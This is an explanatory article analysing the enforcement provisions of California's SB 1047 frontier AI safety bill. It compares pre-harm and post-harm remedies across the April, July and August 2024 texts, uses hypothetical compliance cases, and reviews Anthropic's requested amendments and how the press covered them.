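# Enforcement before and after harm in frontier AI safety bills

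## SB 1047 and the two ways to enforce a safety law

The Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act (Senate Bill 1047, or SB 1047) was a California bill that would have put safety duties on the companies that train the largest AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it on 7 February 2024. The Appropriations Committee amended it on 15 August (LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) dates the printed version with those changes 19 August). The Assembly passed it on 28 August and the Senate on 29 August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

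The bill left enforcement to the state's attorney general, and one dispute was about when the attorney general could sue. The AI company Anthropic objected that an earlier version allowed suits for negligence even if no safety disaster had occurred (Fortune, 2024).

Traffic law offers an everyday version of the same choice. A driver who goes far over the limit past a school can get a fine even if the street was empty. The state punishes the speed because speed is dangerous, and nobody has to show an injury. If the driver hits someone, the injured person can sue for hospital bills and lost wages, and that claim does not exist until there is a crash. Pre-harm enforcement is legal action by the state over unsafe conduct that has not yet hurt anyone, as with the fine. Post-harm enforcement is legal action that becomes available only once the conduct has caused harm. (The comparison is loose in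 one respect. The injured person brings the claim after a crash, whereas under SB 1047 the attorney general would have brought both kinds of case.)

A speeding fine can stop a driver before a crash, but someone must first set a speed limit, which may be wrong for the road. A claim for damages after a crash doesn't depend on that guess, but it comes too late to prevent the injury. California's legislative staff saw the same difficulty with AI. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, leaned towards acting early. It quoted the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, as saying that rules written after concrete harm would almost certainly come too late. A later analysis by the same committee quoted a more balanced warning that early measures based on limited evidence may prove useless or unnecessary,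 while waiting for stronger evidence may make it impossible to reduce the risk.

These arguments concern when to write rules, not when to punish violations. A legislature can write the rules now but penalize a violation only if it hurts someone or is about to. The August amendments did roughly this to SB 1047's main penalty.

### A common simplification

Several accounts of those amendments describe a complete switch from pre-harm to post-harm enforcement. According to Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions*, the attorney general could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. KQED described the change similarly when it covered the veto. Consumer Watchdog's *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor* claimed that even court orders against a developer would be unavailable until after an event.

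The bill's text does not support this. SB 1047 listed several remedies (a remedy is what a court may order once it finds a violation). Some had a harm condition, meaning the words in a statute that say what harm or danger must exist before a remedy is available. These conditions differed from remedy to remedy, and some remedies had none.

Under the 16 April version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a court could order a developer to stop only if there was harm or an imminent risk to public safety, while the civil penalty had no harm condition. The final version, which both houses passed in August, nearly reversed this. The main penalty required harm or an imminent risk, and the line about court orders included neither condition.

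Suppose a developer releases a powerful model without running the tests it had committed to run, and nothing goes wrong. Under the April text, the attorney general could have asked for a penalty but could not have obtained an order to stop unless there was an imminent risk. Under the final text, the attorney general could have asked for the order, but could have asked for the main penalty only if there was an imminent risk. A judge might still have refused the order, because California's general law on such orders sets its own requirements. Harm short of a catastrophe would also have allowed the main penalty, since bodily harm to one person or damage to property was enough.

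The words "imminent risk" also make the two kinds of enforcement harder to distinguish. A penalty for a violation that is about to hurt people is still pre-harm enforcement, but it becomes available only shortly before the harm.

### The attorney general and the remedies

California's attorney general is the state's elected chief law officer, who represents the state in court and can sue businesses that break state laws. In these cases, the attorney general files a civil action, has to prove the violation, and asks the judge for remedies the statute allows. SB 1047 gave the office no power to approve models in advance, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection stressed that the bill created no licensing regime. Developers would have decided for themselves whether to release a model, and the attorney general could then have challenged the decision in court.

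A civil penalty is money that a defendant pays to the state for breaking a law, without a criminal conviction. Because it doesn't compensate anyone, a court can impose it even when nobody has lost anything, which makes it the natural tool for pre-harm enforcement. Under the final bill, the money would have gone into the state's Public Rights Law Enforcement Special Fund.

Damages compensate people harmed by a violation, so they require a loss regardless of the statute's harm condition. Courts can add punitive damages to punish the violator. The final bill listed both kinds.

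An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. For an AI developer that might mean withdrawing a model from the public, or finishing a safety test before release. Injunctions can come before or after harm, and for a danger as large as those in SB 1047 the timing is most of their value. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, wrote that California courts grant them only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. (He was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors.)

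### Reasonable care

Most of the developer's duties depended on the last legal term, reasonable care, which is the care that a reasonable person would take in the same situation. It is the usual test in negligence law, under which people pay for injuries they cause by carelessness. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 2 April, listed among existing laws a section of the Civil Code that makes people responsible for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care. A person hurt by a careless AI developer could already sue under that section without SB 1047.

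A negligence claim requires an injury, so ordinary negligence law already provides enforcement after harm, with the injured person as plaintiff. News reports that the bill first let the state "sue for negligence" before any disaster used the word loosely. The attorney general could have sued over a violation of the bill's duties, with or without an injury. SB 1047 added those written duties and a public official who could enforce them. The more its remedies depended on harm, the closer it came to what negligence law already offered, though a penalty paid to the state would still have been new.

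Until August, the bill required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that their models did not pose an unreasonable risk. The June draft's only definition of the phrase was that it did not mean full or practical certainty. The August amendments replaced this standard with "reasonable care". Calvin said the change was made because models can behave unexpectedly and nobody can foresee every harm.

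The final text also told courts what to look at when they judged a developer's care:

1. the quality of its written safety plan;
2. how faithfully it had followed the plan;
3. how the plan and its execution compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models;
4. how rigorously it had investigated, documented and managed the risks.

All four were relevant and none was conclusive.

### Which models, and which harms

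The duties applied only to covered models, which were broadly those trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a computing cost above $100 million. The developer made its own reasonable estimate of the cost, using average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training. A company that trained an existing covered model further, known as fine-tuning, became the developer of a new covered model if the extra training used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

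In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated that the most advanced existing models had used about a tenth of the threshold amount of computing power. From 2027 the state's Government Operations Agency could have changed the computing thresholds by regulation, but the dollar figures could change only with inflation or by a new law. The committee noted that if computing became cheap enough, a model could pass 10^26 operations, prove capable of great harm, and still fall outside the bill because its training had cost too little. The April draft had no cost requirement, and it also covered models trained with enough computing power to match the performance of a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations.

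What developers had to guard against was critical harm, which the final text divided into four kinds:

1. the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that results in mass casualties;
2. mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model carries out or gives precise instructions for;
3. mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it (one requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence);
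4. other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

In each case, a covered model, or a copy or modified version of one, had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it. Harm from information the model provided did not count if an ordinary person could reasonably find the same information elsewhere. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a plain-language guide to the August text, explained that judges would often ask whether the attacker could have done the same damage without the developer's activities. The term "critical harm" defined the dangers that the duties covered, but the harm conditions on the remedies did not use it, so a single injury could make a penalty available even though the bill was about mass casualties.

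### What developers had to do

SB 1047 required a developer, before training a covered model, to protect it against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol, which was the developer's plan for preventing critical harm. The protocol had to set out protections and a testing procedure, explain how the tests allowed for later modification of the model, and describe the conditions under which the developer would shut the model down. The bill did not dictate the technical methods, but the protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed it. This mattered for enforcement because an attorney general could then compare the company's conduct with its protocol.

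The developer would also have had to carry out the protocol as written, put senior staff in charge of compliance and review the protocol every year. The public would have seen a redacted copy, and the attorney general could have asked for the full one. From 2026 an outside auditor would have checked compliance annually. Developers would have had 72 hours to report any safety incident that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces) or a model doing something nobody had requested.

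The developer had further duties before releasing the model or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation. It had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and keep records of the tests detailed enough for others to repeat them. It also had to take reasonable care to install safeguards and to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that investigators could trace the model's actions, and any critical harm that resulted, back to the model.

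The bill also prohibited developers from releasing a covered model, or using it for purposes beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Earlier drafts had told developers to "refrain" from releasing such a model. After consulting a dictionary definition, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection worried that this verb arguably asked developers only to try their best, so its amendments made the provision an explicit prohibition. The April draft had also told developers not to begin training if there was an unreasonable risk. The final text did not ban training, but it required developers to take reasonable care to keep models from posing such risks.

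"Unreasonable risk" has no numerical threshold. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* explained it as a risk that a reasonable person would not find reasonable, which is how lawyers use the phrase but gives an engineer little to measure. A court would have had to judge the danger as it stood when the developer released the model, so a company could have broken the ban on the day of release even if the model never hurt anyone.

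## Penalties before harm in the original bill

Section 22606 of SB 1047 gave the attorney general the power to sue. Until 16 April 2024, its opening sentence said that the attorney general "shall commence" a civil action on reasonable cause to believe that someone was violating the act. An amendment that day changed the sentence to say that an attorney general who "finds" a violation "may bring" a civil action. The marked-up bill that the California Legislature printed that day shows both wordings.

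Read literally, the old wording required the attorney general to sue whenever there were good grounds to suspect a violation, even a certificate filed late. The new wording let the attorney general choose whether to sue and required more than suspicion, although a judge would still have decided whether the violation had occurred.

The same amendments removed a sentence that made defendants jointly and severally liable for penalties, which would have let the state collect the full amount from any one of them. They kept a narrower rule: if a company had arranged its corporate structure "purposely and unreasonably" to limit liability, and the structure would frustrate the state's recovery, the court had to treat the affiliated companies as one. A developer could not have avoided a penalty by putting its model in a subsidiary with no money.

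### From a violation to a lawsuit

A case would have started with a breach of one of the developer's duties. In the April version of the bill, many of those duties applied only to developers without a "limited duty exemption." A developer could claim the exemption if it could reasonably exclude the possibility that its model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. A hazardous capability was the ability to enable a critical harm that would be significantly more difficult to cause without such a model. A developer without the exemption had to test the model's capabilities after training, following its own safety and security protocol.

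The bill gave some protection for honest mistakes. A developer that wrongly but in good faith claimed the exemption before training still counted as compliant with the exemption rules if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements. A claim was unreasonable, and therefore unprotected, if the developer had ignored a foreseeable risk, such as one that another developer had already identified in a comparable model.

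The state would have learned of most breaches from developers' own filings. The bill created a Frontier Model Division within the state's Department of Technology, and developers without an exemption had to send it their protocols and an annual certificate of compliance. The chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign the certificate, which had to include the results of the capability tests. The certificate was an ordinary signed statement in the California Legislature's 8 April text, but the 16 April amendments put it under penalty of perjury, so an executive whose company had skipped a test would have had to disclose the gap or risk a criminal charge. Employees could also report breaches directly to the attorney general, and the bill prohibited developers from retaliating against them.

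The Division's job was to review the certificates and advise the attorney general on potential violations. It could not sue, fine a company or order a model offline. Section 22606 did not require the attorney general to wait for the Division's advice, so a tip from an employee could have been enough to start a case.

The Division also had to draft model jury instructions, which are suggested explanations of the law for judges to give to juries. Until 16 April, these were for lawsuits by people injured by a model's hazardous capability. The amendments changed them to cover lawsuits over violations of the developer's duties, whether or not there was an injury. But the Division still had to consider whether following the protocol might have avoided "a particular harm", a factor that makes little sense in cases without harm.

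The Senate Judiciary Committee thought this oversight might be too weak. Its April analysis suggested a larger role for the Division and the attorney general, perhaps with audits by the government or accredited outsiders. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, had told the committee that developers should not be "grading their own homework". It wanted the bill to let the Division audit developers or to require independent audits.

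In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed amendments that partly did this. From 2028 a developer would have needed a certificate from an accredited auditor before it could use or release a covered model. The committee also moved the Division into the Government Operations Agency, under a new five-member board, and abolished the limited duty exemption. Wiener accepted the amendments at the hearing on 18 June, according to the transcript published by CalMatters, a California news organization. The amendments would have made some cases much simpler for the attorney general, because a missing audit certificate is easier to prove than an unreasonable risk.

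### What the court could order

Once the state proved a violation, the court could award "any" of the remedies in section 22606. The harm condition appeared only in the paragraph on preventive relief (court orders meant to prevent harm), which limited relief "pursuant to this paragraph" to cases of "harm or an imminent risk or threat to public safety". The table compares the April text with the two committees' summaries.

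| Remedy | Condition in the April text | Condition in the committees' summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Injunction, restraining order, or deletion of the model and its weights | Harm, or an imminent risk or threat to public safety | The same |
| Damages, or full shutdown of the model | None stated | Harm, or an imminent risk or threat to public safety |
| Civil penalty | None stated | None stated |

A full shutdown, in the middle row, meant that the model and all its copies stopped running on every computer the company controlled, which is about as severe as an injunction gets. Yet the bill put it in a separate paragraph on "other relief as the court deems appropriate", which had no harm condition. On a literal reading, a judge would have needed an imminent danger to issue a temporary restraining order but not to order a full shutdown.

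It seems unlikely that anyone intended this gap. A developer could have argued that a shutdown order was in substance preventive relief, and the committees' summaries would have supported that argument. The gap hardly mattered for damages, which require a loss anyway.

The civil penalty was clear. It had its own paragraph, which required only a violation. The maximum was 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor, for a first violation and 30 percent for any later one.

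Apart from excluding salaries, the bill did not specify what counted as a development cost. Most of the cost would presumably have been computing power, and a company that trained its model in its own data center could have disputed how much of the hardware to include. The $100 million threshold for covered models, which was in the bill by 5 June, used market prices, but the penalty clause referred only to the cost of development. A company with unusually cheap computing power could therefore have had a covered model whose penalty base was below $100 million.

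The maximum penalty also did not depend on how serious the violation was. It was the same for a late incident report as for releasing a model without any safeguards. Section 22606 set no minimum and listed no factors for choosing an amount, so it was left to the judge's discretion to account for seriousness.

### A skipped test

Suppose a company without an exemption spends $100 million on computing power, data and other non-labor costs to develop a covered model, plus $50 million on salaries. Its protocol commits it to having outside experts give the finished model extra training and then test whether it can help someone make a biological weapon. The company is behind schedule, so it skips the test and releases the model. A year later, nobody has been harmed.

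The salaries don't count, so the maximum penalty for a first violation is 10 percent of $100 million, or $10 million. If the company repeats the violation with a model that cost the same, the maximum is $30 million.

Under the April text, the attorney general would have had to prove that:

1. the model was a covered model, because of the computing power used to train it or because its performance was comparable;
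2. the defendant was its developer;
3. the model had no valid limited duty exemption;
4. the company had a duty to run the test and did not run it.

The state would also have needed evidence of the development cost, because the maximum penalty depended on it. Under the June amendments, the state would no longer have had to deal with the exemption, but it would have had to show that the computing power cost more than $100 million at market prices.

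The attorney general would not have had to show that the model was dangerous or that the test would have found anything. If the company had run the test late and the model had passed, the delay would still have been a violation, though a judge might well have reduced the penalty to a small fraction of the maximum.

The bill was less clear about when the 30 percent rate would have applied. By skipping the test, the company broke both the duty to test and the duty to carry out its protocol as written. Filing a false certificate would have been another breach. The state could have argued that one of these breaches was a "subsequent violation" and asked for up to $40 million over a single episode ($10 million plus $30 million). The company would have replied that a violation is subsequent only if a court has already penalized an earlier one. The bill did not define the term, and both readings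 seem possible to me.

An order to run the missing test counted as preventive relief, so it would have been harder to get than the money. The state might have argued that an untested model of this size was itself an imminent risk, but a year without incident would have counted against it. The likely result is that the company could have owed $10 million for skipping the test and still not had to run it. (The August amendments later reversed this arrangement of the harm conditions.)

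A skipped test is also easy to prove, because the protocol specifies the test and the records show whether it took place. Before any harm occurred, the attorney general could also have enforced the bill's ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, with the same maximum penalty. That would have required persuading a judge that the risk was unreasonable without an injury as evidence. Anthropic's objection to suits before a disaster is stronger for that kind of case than for a skipped test.

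### What the committees and the July hearing made of it

Neither committee commented specifically on the missing harm condition. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis covered the conditional remedies in one paragraph and the penalties in the next. The committee was more concerned that the bill was vague, because so many of its definitions and standards used the word "reasonable" that it was unclear how anyone would interpret them. It wanted concrete benchmarks so that developers would know what to do and public prosecutors could hold them to it. Clear standards matter more for a penalty before harm than for one after it, because the court has only the standard to go on.

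The June summary by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the same penalty of 10 and then 30 percent, again without a harm condition. The summary is weaker evidence about the June bill than it looks, because it repeats the Senate committee's April wording almost exactly, including the "reasonable cause to believe" test and the general rule on joint liability, both of which the 16 April amendments had deleted. Still, none of the amendments the Assembly committee described changed the penalty. Instead, Wiener promised to restructure the enforcement scheme with the Assembly Judiciary Committee.

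The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of trade associations, told the Assembly committee that developers would face "harsh penalties, including potential criminal liability" under vague and impractical requirements. The mention of criminal liability presumably referred to perjury, because the penalties in section 22606 were civil.

When the Assembly Judiciary Committee heard the bill on 2 July, Assembly Member Joe Patterson said that testing the models was not a bad idea but that the penalties might be "heavy handed" for something the state was not yet testing (transcript in CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary*, 2024). He wondered whether California could begin with tests and reports, and he worried that the penalties would deter investors.

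Wiener answered that only the attorney general could sue, and that the office did not have the capacity to "run around suing everyone". He compared this with housing law, where he said the attorney general had almost never sued, and only in the most extreme situations. That is a reasonable prediction of how often the state would have used the power, but a later attorney general with more staff or different priorities could have brought many more cases under the same text.

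Wiener then described the liability as narrower than it was, saying that a developer could be sued only if it had not done the required testing and catastrophic harm had followed. The April penalty clause contained no such requirement, and neither committee's summary mentioned one. Wiener was contrasting the bill with ordinary injury law, and his description fits a claim for damages better than a claim for a penalty. But Patterson had asked about the penalties, and a member who relied on the answer would have thought that the company in the example above owed nothing.

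Patterson also asked why the attorney general needed a new power if people could already sue over harm. Wiener replied that the bill defined a specific duty to do safety testing, with the aim of making it less likely that injury law would ever be needed. This is an argument for enforcement before harm, and it fits badly with his earlier answer. If the state could act only after a catastrophe, a developer that skipped testing would have faced no penalty until it was too late for testing to help.

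Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, testified for the bill and said voluntary commitments could not reliably ensure safety without "actual incentives" behind them. As evidence, he said that Meta and Microsoft had disbanded responsible-AI teams and that safety staff had left OpenAI. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley who testified against the bill, thought a mandate was premature. He said developers already felt peer pressure to do well on safety benchmarks, and the state could require tests later if companies understood the risks and still did not run them. Assembly Member Damon Connolly asked him whether that meant waiting for a catastrophe.

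The committee approved the bill that day by nine votes to one, with amendments that went into the text on 3 July, according to the legislative tracking service LegiPlex.

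## What the August 2024 amendments changed

On 23 July, three weeks after the Assembly Judiciary Committee approved the bill, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee. The company did not support the bill as it stood but promised to do so if the legislature made all the changes listed in the letter. It objected mainly that the state could seek large penalties over the quality of a company's safety plan even if nobody had been harmed. Anthropic thought the science of AI safety was too young for that, and it wanted the bill to rely mostly on the threat of liability after a catastrophe.

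It did not ask California to give up pre-harm enforcement altogether. It would have kept it for:

1. failing to develop, publish or implement a safety and security protocol (the company would have chosen the content);
2. making materially false statements about the protocol;
3. "imminent, catastrophic risks to public safety".

The Appropriations Committee approved an amended bill on 15 August by 11 votes to 3, according to LegiPlex, and the Assembly amended it again on 22 August. Wiener conceded that the changes did not reflect "100%" of Anthropic's requests, in a statement quoted in TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*. The table compares the main requests with the bill that both houses passed.

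| What Anthropic asked for | What the final text did |
|---|---|
| Pre-harm enforcement only for protocol failures, false statements and imminent catastrophic risk | Limited the main penalty to harm or an imminent risk, but left court orders without a harm condition |
| Make the quality of the protocol a factor in judging reasonable care after a catastrophe | Adopted, and not only for catastrophes |
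| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Adopted, but some of its powers went to the Government Operations Agency |
| Drop the requirement for uniform public price lists | Adopted |
| Drop the references to perjury | Adopted |
| Count a fine-tuned model as new only if the extra training cost $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost, whichever was greater | Adopted the $10 million figure only |
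| Replace deletion of a model's weights with "full securing", which would preserve a few well-guarded copies | Named neither remedy |
| Remove contractors from the whistleblower rules | Narrowed the contractors' duties but did not remove them |
| Drop the customer checks by operators of computing clusters | Not adopted |
| Allow 15 days instead of 72 hours to report a safety incident | Not adopted |
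| Remove the catch-all category of critical harm | Not adopted |

The legislature limited penalties more than Anthropic had asked. A company that never wrote a safety protocol, or wrote one and ignored it, would not have faced the main penalty until the failure hurt someone or was about to. Anthropic had been willing to let the state act against such violations before then, and they are among the easiest to prove.

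The final bill prohibited false or materially misleading statements about a protocol, but only if they also violated another state law. Here too, the main penalty applied only if there was harm or an imminent risk. Without either, the state would have had to rely on whatever penalty the other law carried.

Anthropic had asked for an exception for imminent *catastrophic* risks, but the legislature left "catastrophic" out of the final clause. A smaller danger could therefore have led to a penalty.

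### The wording of the penalty clause

In the 3 July version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a list of harms limited injunctions, but the civil penalty had no harm condition. The August amendments removed the list from injunctions and added a nearly identical one to the main civil penalty.

The amendments also changed what had to cause the harm, from the covered model in the July version to the violation in the final text published by the California Legislature. To collect the main penalty, the attorney general would have had to prove a violation, a harm and a causal link between them. Suppose a developer filed its annual compliance statement two months late, and in those two months a thief used its model to empty a shop's bank account. The state could not have collected the main penalty, because the model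 played a part in the loss but the late filing did not.

That link is harder to prove when someone else commits the crime, and the bill did not settle whether the developer would then count as a cause. It defined critical harm as harm that a model "caused or materially enabled", but the penalty clause used only "causes". A developer could have argued that the legislature left out enabling on purpose and that the thief, not the developer, caused the loss. The state would have replied that under ordinary negligence law, a careless person can be a cause of a foreseeable crime.

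The harms themselves could be small:

- "Death or bodily harm to another human" covered an injury to one person. The injury did not have to be serious, whereas part of the definition of critical harm required "great bodily injury".
- "Harm to property" had no minimum value. The corresponding figure for critical harm was $500 million.
- "Theft or misappropriation of property" had no minimum value either.

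Silicon Republic incorrectly reported that the amended bill let the state sue only after a "catastrophic event". Anthropic had asked the legislature to focus on "actual catastrophes", and the report may have mistaken that request for what the amendments did. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) was more accurate, describing penalties for actual harm or imminent threats to public safety. The Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024) was also more accurate.

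Most of the developer's duties still concerned critical harm, so a small injury involving a large model would not always have led to a penalty. If a chatbot gave one person bad medical advice, the state could not have collected a penalty just because that person fell ill. But suppose a developer left out the safeguards against cyberattacks that its protocol required, and a criminal then used the model to disable one clinic's computers. The developer would have broken a duty meant to prevent disasters. If the state could prove that this breach caused the damage, the main penalty would have been available, even though the damage was far below $500 million.

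The amendments kept the maximum penalty at 10 percent of the market price of the computing power used in training for a first violation, and 30 percent for a later one. The legislature had already switched to this base from the cost of development by 3 July, which avoided disputes about what a company's own hardware had cost. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, the maximums were $20 million and $60 million. As in the July version, the penalties applied only to violations from 2026 onwards.

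### A skipped audit

The final bill moved the start of annual audits up from 2028 to 2026. A developer that did not hire an auditor in 2026 would clearly violate the bill, even if there were no evidence that its model was dangerous.

Under the July penalty clause, a developer that skipped a required audit could have owed up to 10 percent of its computing cost. Under the final text, it would have owed no civil penalty, because the missing audit had not caused harm and was not an imminent risk. The attorney general could still have asked a judge to order the audit, and the bill allowed the state to recover its legal fees.

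A late audit could have delayed the state in learning of a danger, though the developer might have argued that the state had lost very little because the audit could still take place. A company that suspected its auditor would find something serious could have put off a bad report for a while and faced nothing worse than a lawsuit and an order to comply.

### Stolen model weights

Suppose a developer trains a model with $200 million of computing power but protects it carelessly, and intruders copy the weights. Nobody has used the stolen copy to hurt anyone.

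The state would have had a good case for a penalty of up to $20 million. The bill required reasonable cybersecurity protections against unauthorized access to the model, which were meant to prevent this kind of theft. The penalty clause covered theft even if it caused no further injury.

The developer could have argued that it was the victim and that the legislature can't have meant to fine a company for losing its own property. But the clause required bodily harm to be to "another human" and did not similarly require the property to belong to someone else. The developer might also have argued that copying a file is not theft if the original stays where it was. The word "misappropriation" weakens that argument, because lawyers use it for the taking of trade secrets, and the bill's definition of a safety incident included the "theft" and "misappropriation" of model weights.

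A better defense would have been that the security was reasonable and the intruders were exceptionally skilled. If that were true, there would have been no violation, and the theft alone could not have led to a penalty. If the security was poor but the attempted theft failed, the state would have had to show an imminent risk instead.

Under the amended bill, a developer could have been punished well before a catastrophe if its model weights were stolen. The bill formally required harm, but the only immediate loss might have been the developer's own.

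### A model that helps with a weapon

Suppose a developer releases a model without adequate safeguards, and outside researchers find that it gives real help with making a biological weapon, beyond what an ordinary person could find elsewhere. Nobody is known to have tried to use the model to make one.

The state might well have been able to prove a violation, because the bill prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. But without an injury or a theft, the penalty would have depended on whether the violation "constitutes an imminent risk or threat to public safety".

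The attorney general would have argued that the threat was imminent because anyone with access to the model could already ask it for help, and a person planning an attack has every reason to keep quiet about it. The developer would have answered that making such a weapon takes materials, skill and probably months of work, and that the state could not name anyone who had started. If the model had been available for a year without an attack, the developer would have cited that too.

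Both sides could be right about the facts and still disagree about the penalty, because the bill did not define "imminent".

### The meaning of "imminent risk"

An imminent harm is one that is about to happen, but an imminent *risk* is less clear, since a risk can exist today even if the injury would come much later. A judge could have required either a serious danger at the time of the violation or an injury that was about to happen. The weapon case would probably have met only the first, broader test.

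The rest of the bill gives the developer some support. The ban on release used "unreasonable risk", while the penalty clause used "imminent risk". Courts usually try to give different words different meanings, so the legislature presumably thought that some risks were unreasonable without being imminent. On that reading, a company could have broken the ban without owing the main penalty.

The words "or threat" create a smaller ambiguity, but "imminent" probably describes "threat" as well as "risk". If it described only "risk", any threat to public safety would have been enough, however distant, and much of the harm condition would have been pointless. The press summaries in Campus Technology and the Los Angeles Times also referred to imminent threats.

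The amended text used the verb "constitutes", which is stricter than the verbs in two descriptions of it. Calvin described the amendment as covering violations that "actually cause harm or imminent risk", and the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* used "pose". A skipped test might cause a risk by leading to a dangerous release, without being a risk in itself. The state could have avoided this problem by suing over the release instead, but it would then have had to prove that the risk was unreasonable.

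Other California law gives only limited help in defining "imminent." In self-defense cases, a danger is imminent only if a person must deal with it at once, and fear of a future attack is not enough, however likely the attack is. A developer would have preferred that definition, but it exists to limit private violence, and a judge might have seen little reason to apply it to a law meant to protect the public. Federal courts have read the word more broadly in hazardous-waste cases, where a present threat can count as imminent even if people would not fall ill until much later. The attorney general would have preferred that reading, though it would not have bound a California court interpreting SB 1047.

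California's next frontier AI bill, SB 53 of 2025, used a similar idea for reporting. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, developers would have 15 days to report a critical incident, but only 24 hours if there was an imminent threat. The shorter deadline suggests that an imminent threat is one too urgent to wait two weeks. This is weak evidence about SB 1047, since a legislature may want prompt notice of a danger without wanting to fine the developer $20 million for it.

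A judge could reasonably have ruled either way in the weapon case. Evidence that someone was already using the model to prepare an attack would have greatly strengthened the state's position. But a penalty at that point would have come very late for a rule meant to stop the release.

### Smaller penalties that needed no harm

The new condition applied only to the main penalty. The final bill let the attorney general seek other civil penalties without showing any harm or imminent risk:

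- Operators of computing clusters (the large data centers that rent out computing power) could owe money if they did not identify and check customers who bought enough to train a covered model. The ceiling was $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for a later one, with a total of $10 million for related violations.
- Auditors could owe money if they lied in a report, or broke the audit rules intentionally or recklessly.
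- Developers and their contractors could owe money for silencing or punishing whistleblowers, if the conduct would also violate the Labor Code. The Labor Code set the amount.

Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047*, a guide to the amended bill, said that developers would face no civil penalties without harm or an imminent risk. That was slightly too broad, because the whistleblower penalty required neither. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* correctly listed the exceptions but gave $50,000 as the figure for all of them, although the bill referred to the Labor Code for whistleblower cases.

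The auditor penalties also had drafting problems. Read literally, the $50,000 ceiling applied to a first violation of the section on computing clusters, so the only limit on the penalty for an auditor's first violation was the $10 million total. For lying in an audit report, the clause cited paragraph 6, which required developers to publish the report, instead of paragraph 7, which banned misrepresentation. The second mistake would probably not have mattered, because a knowing lie was also an intentional breach of the audit rules.

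Oddly, this arrangement meant that an auditor who did reckless work could have owed a penalty even if the model was harmless, but a developer who never hired an auditor could not have. The amendments also sharply reduced the maximum penalty for cluster operators. The July bill had applied the same percentages to them as to developers, which meant a maximum of at least $10 million for a model that cost $100 million to train.

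The amendments also removed the penalty of perjury for false compliance certificates, which had been the bill's only criminal sanction.

### Each remedy before and after

The table compares the 3 July text with the final one. In both versions the state first had to prove a violation.

| Remedy | Harm condition on 3 July | Harm condition in the final text |
|---|---|---|
| Main civil penalty on developers | None | The violation causes death, bodily harm, harm to property or theft, or constitutes an imminent risk or threat to public safety |
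| Injunction | The model has caused one of those harms, or is itself an imminent risk or threat | None stated |
| Full shutdown or deletion of the model | The same as for an injunction | None stated; the text no longer named these orders |
| Damages and punitive damages | None stated, but damages require a loss | The same |
| Penalty on cluster operators | None | None, with much lower ceilings |
| Penalty on auditors | No such penalty | None |
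| Penalty for whistleblower violations | None | None, if the conduct would also violate the Labor Code |

As the July column shows, by 3 July the legislature had made full-shutdown orders subject to the same harm condition as other injunctions, an important change from the April text.

The August amendments removed the condition on injunctions and the references to shutdown and deletion. A judge could still have ordered a shutdown or deletion in a suitable case, because the bill allowed injunctions in general and "any other relief that the court deems appropriate". However, the statute would not have specifically mentioned such drastic orders.

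The July bill had also let the Labor Commissioner, the official who enforces California's employment laws, sue over whistleblower violations and recover the same remedies. The final enforcement section gave that power only to the attorney general. Anthropic had objected to new powers for both officials.

### Why the sponsors agreed, and what critics said

Calvin, whose organization sponsored the bill, said the new limit on penalties was a response to "stakeholder concerns about premature enforcement". He thought the amended bill would still protect the public. He also said the drafters wanted the conditions for injunctions to match existing California law more closely. Wiener said in his public statement that the amendments addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and many others in the industry.

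There was also a political reason for the amendments. Christian Grose, a political scientist at the University of Southern California, told the Los Angeles Times that some of the changes might make the bill more likely to pass. On the day of the committee vote, eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Newsom urging him to veto the bill if the Assembly passed it.

Complaints that the amendments had weakened the bill began almost immediately. TechCrunch's report, excerpted in Slashdot's *California Weakens Bill To Prevent AI Disasters Before Final Vote*, attributed the amendments to pressure from Silicon Valley and said that the state would have less power. The Los Angeles Times reported that some people believed the changes weakened the bill.

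The critics' complaint was fair for the main penalty, as the case of the skipped audit shows. It is weaker for injunctions, which the amended bill no longer expressly conditioned on harm. How much injunctions made up for the lost penalty would have depended on how willing judges were to grant them.

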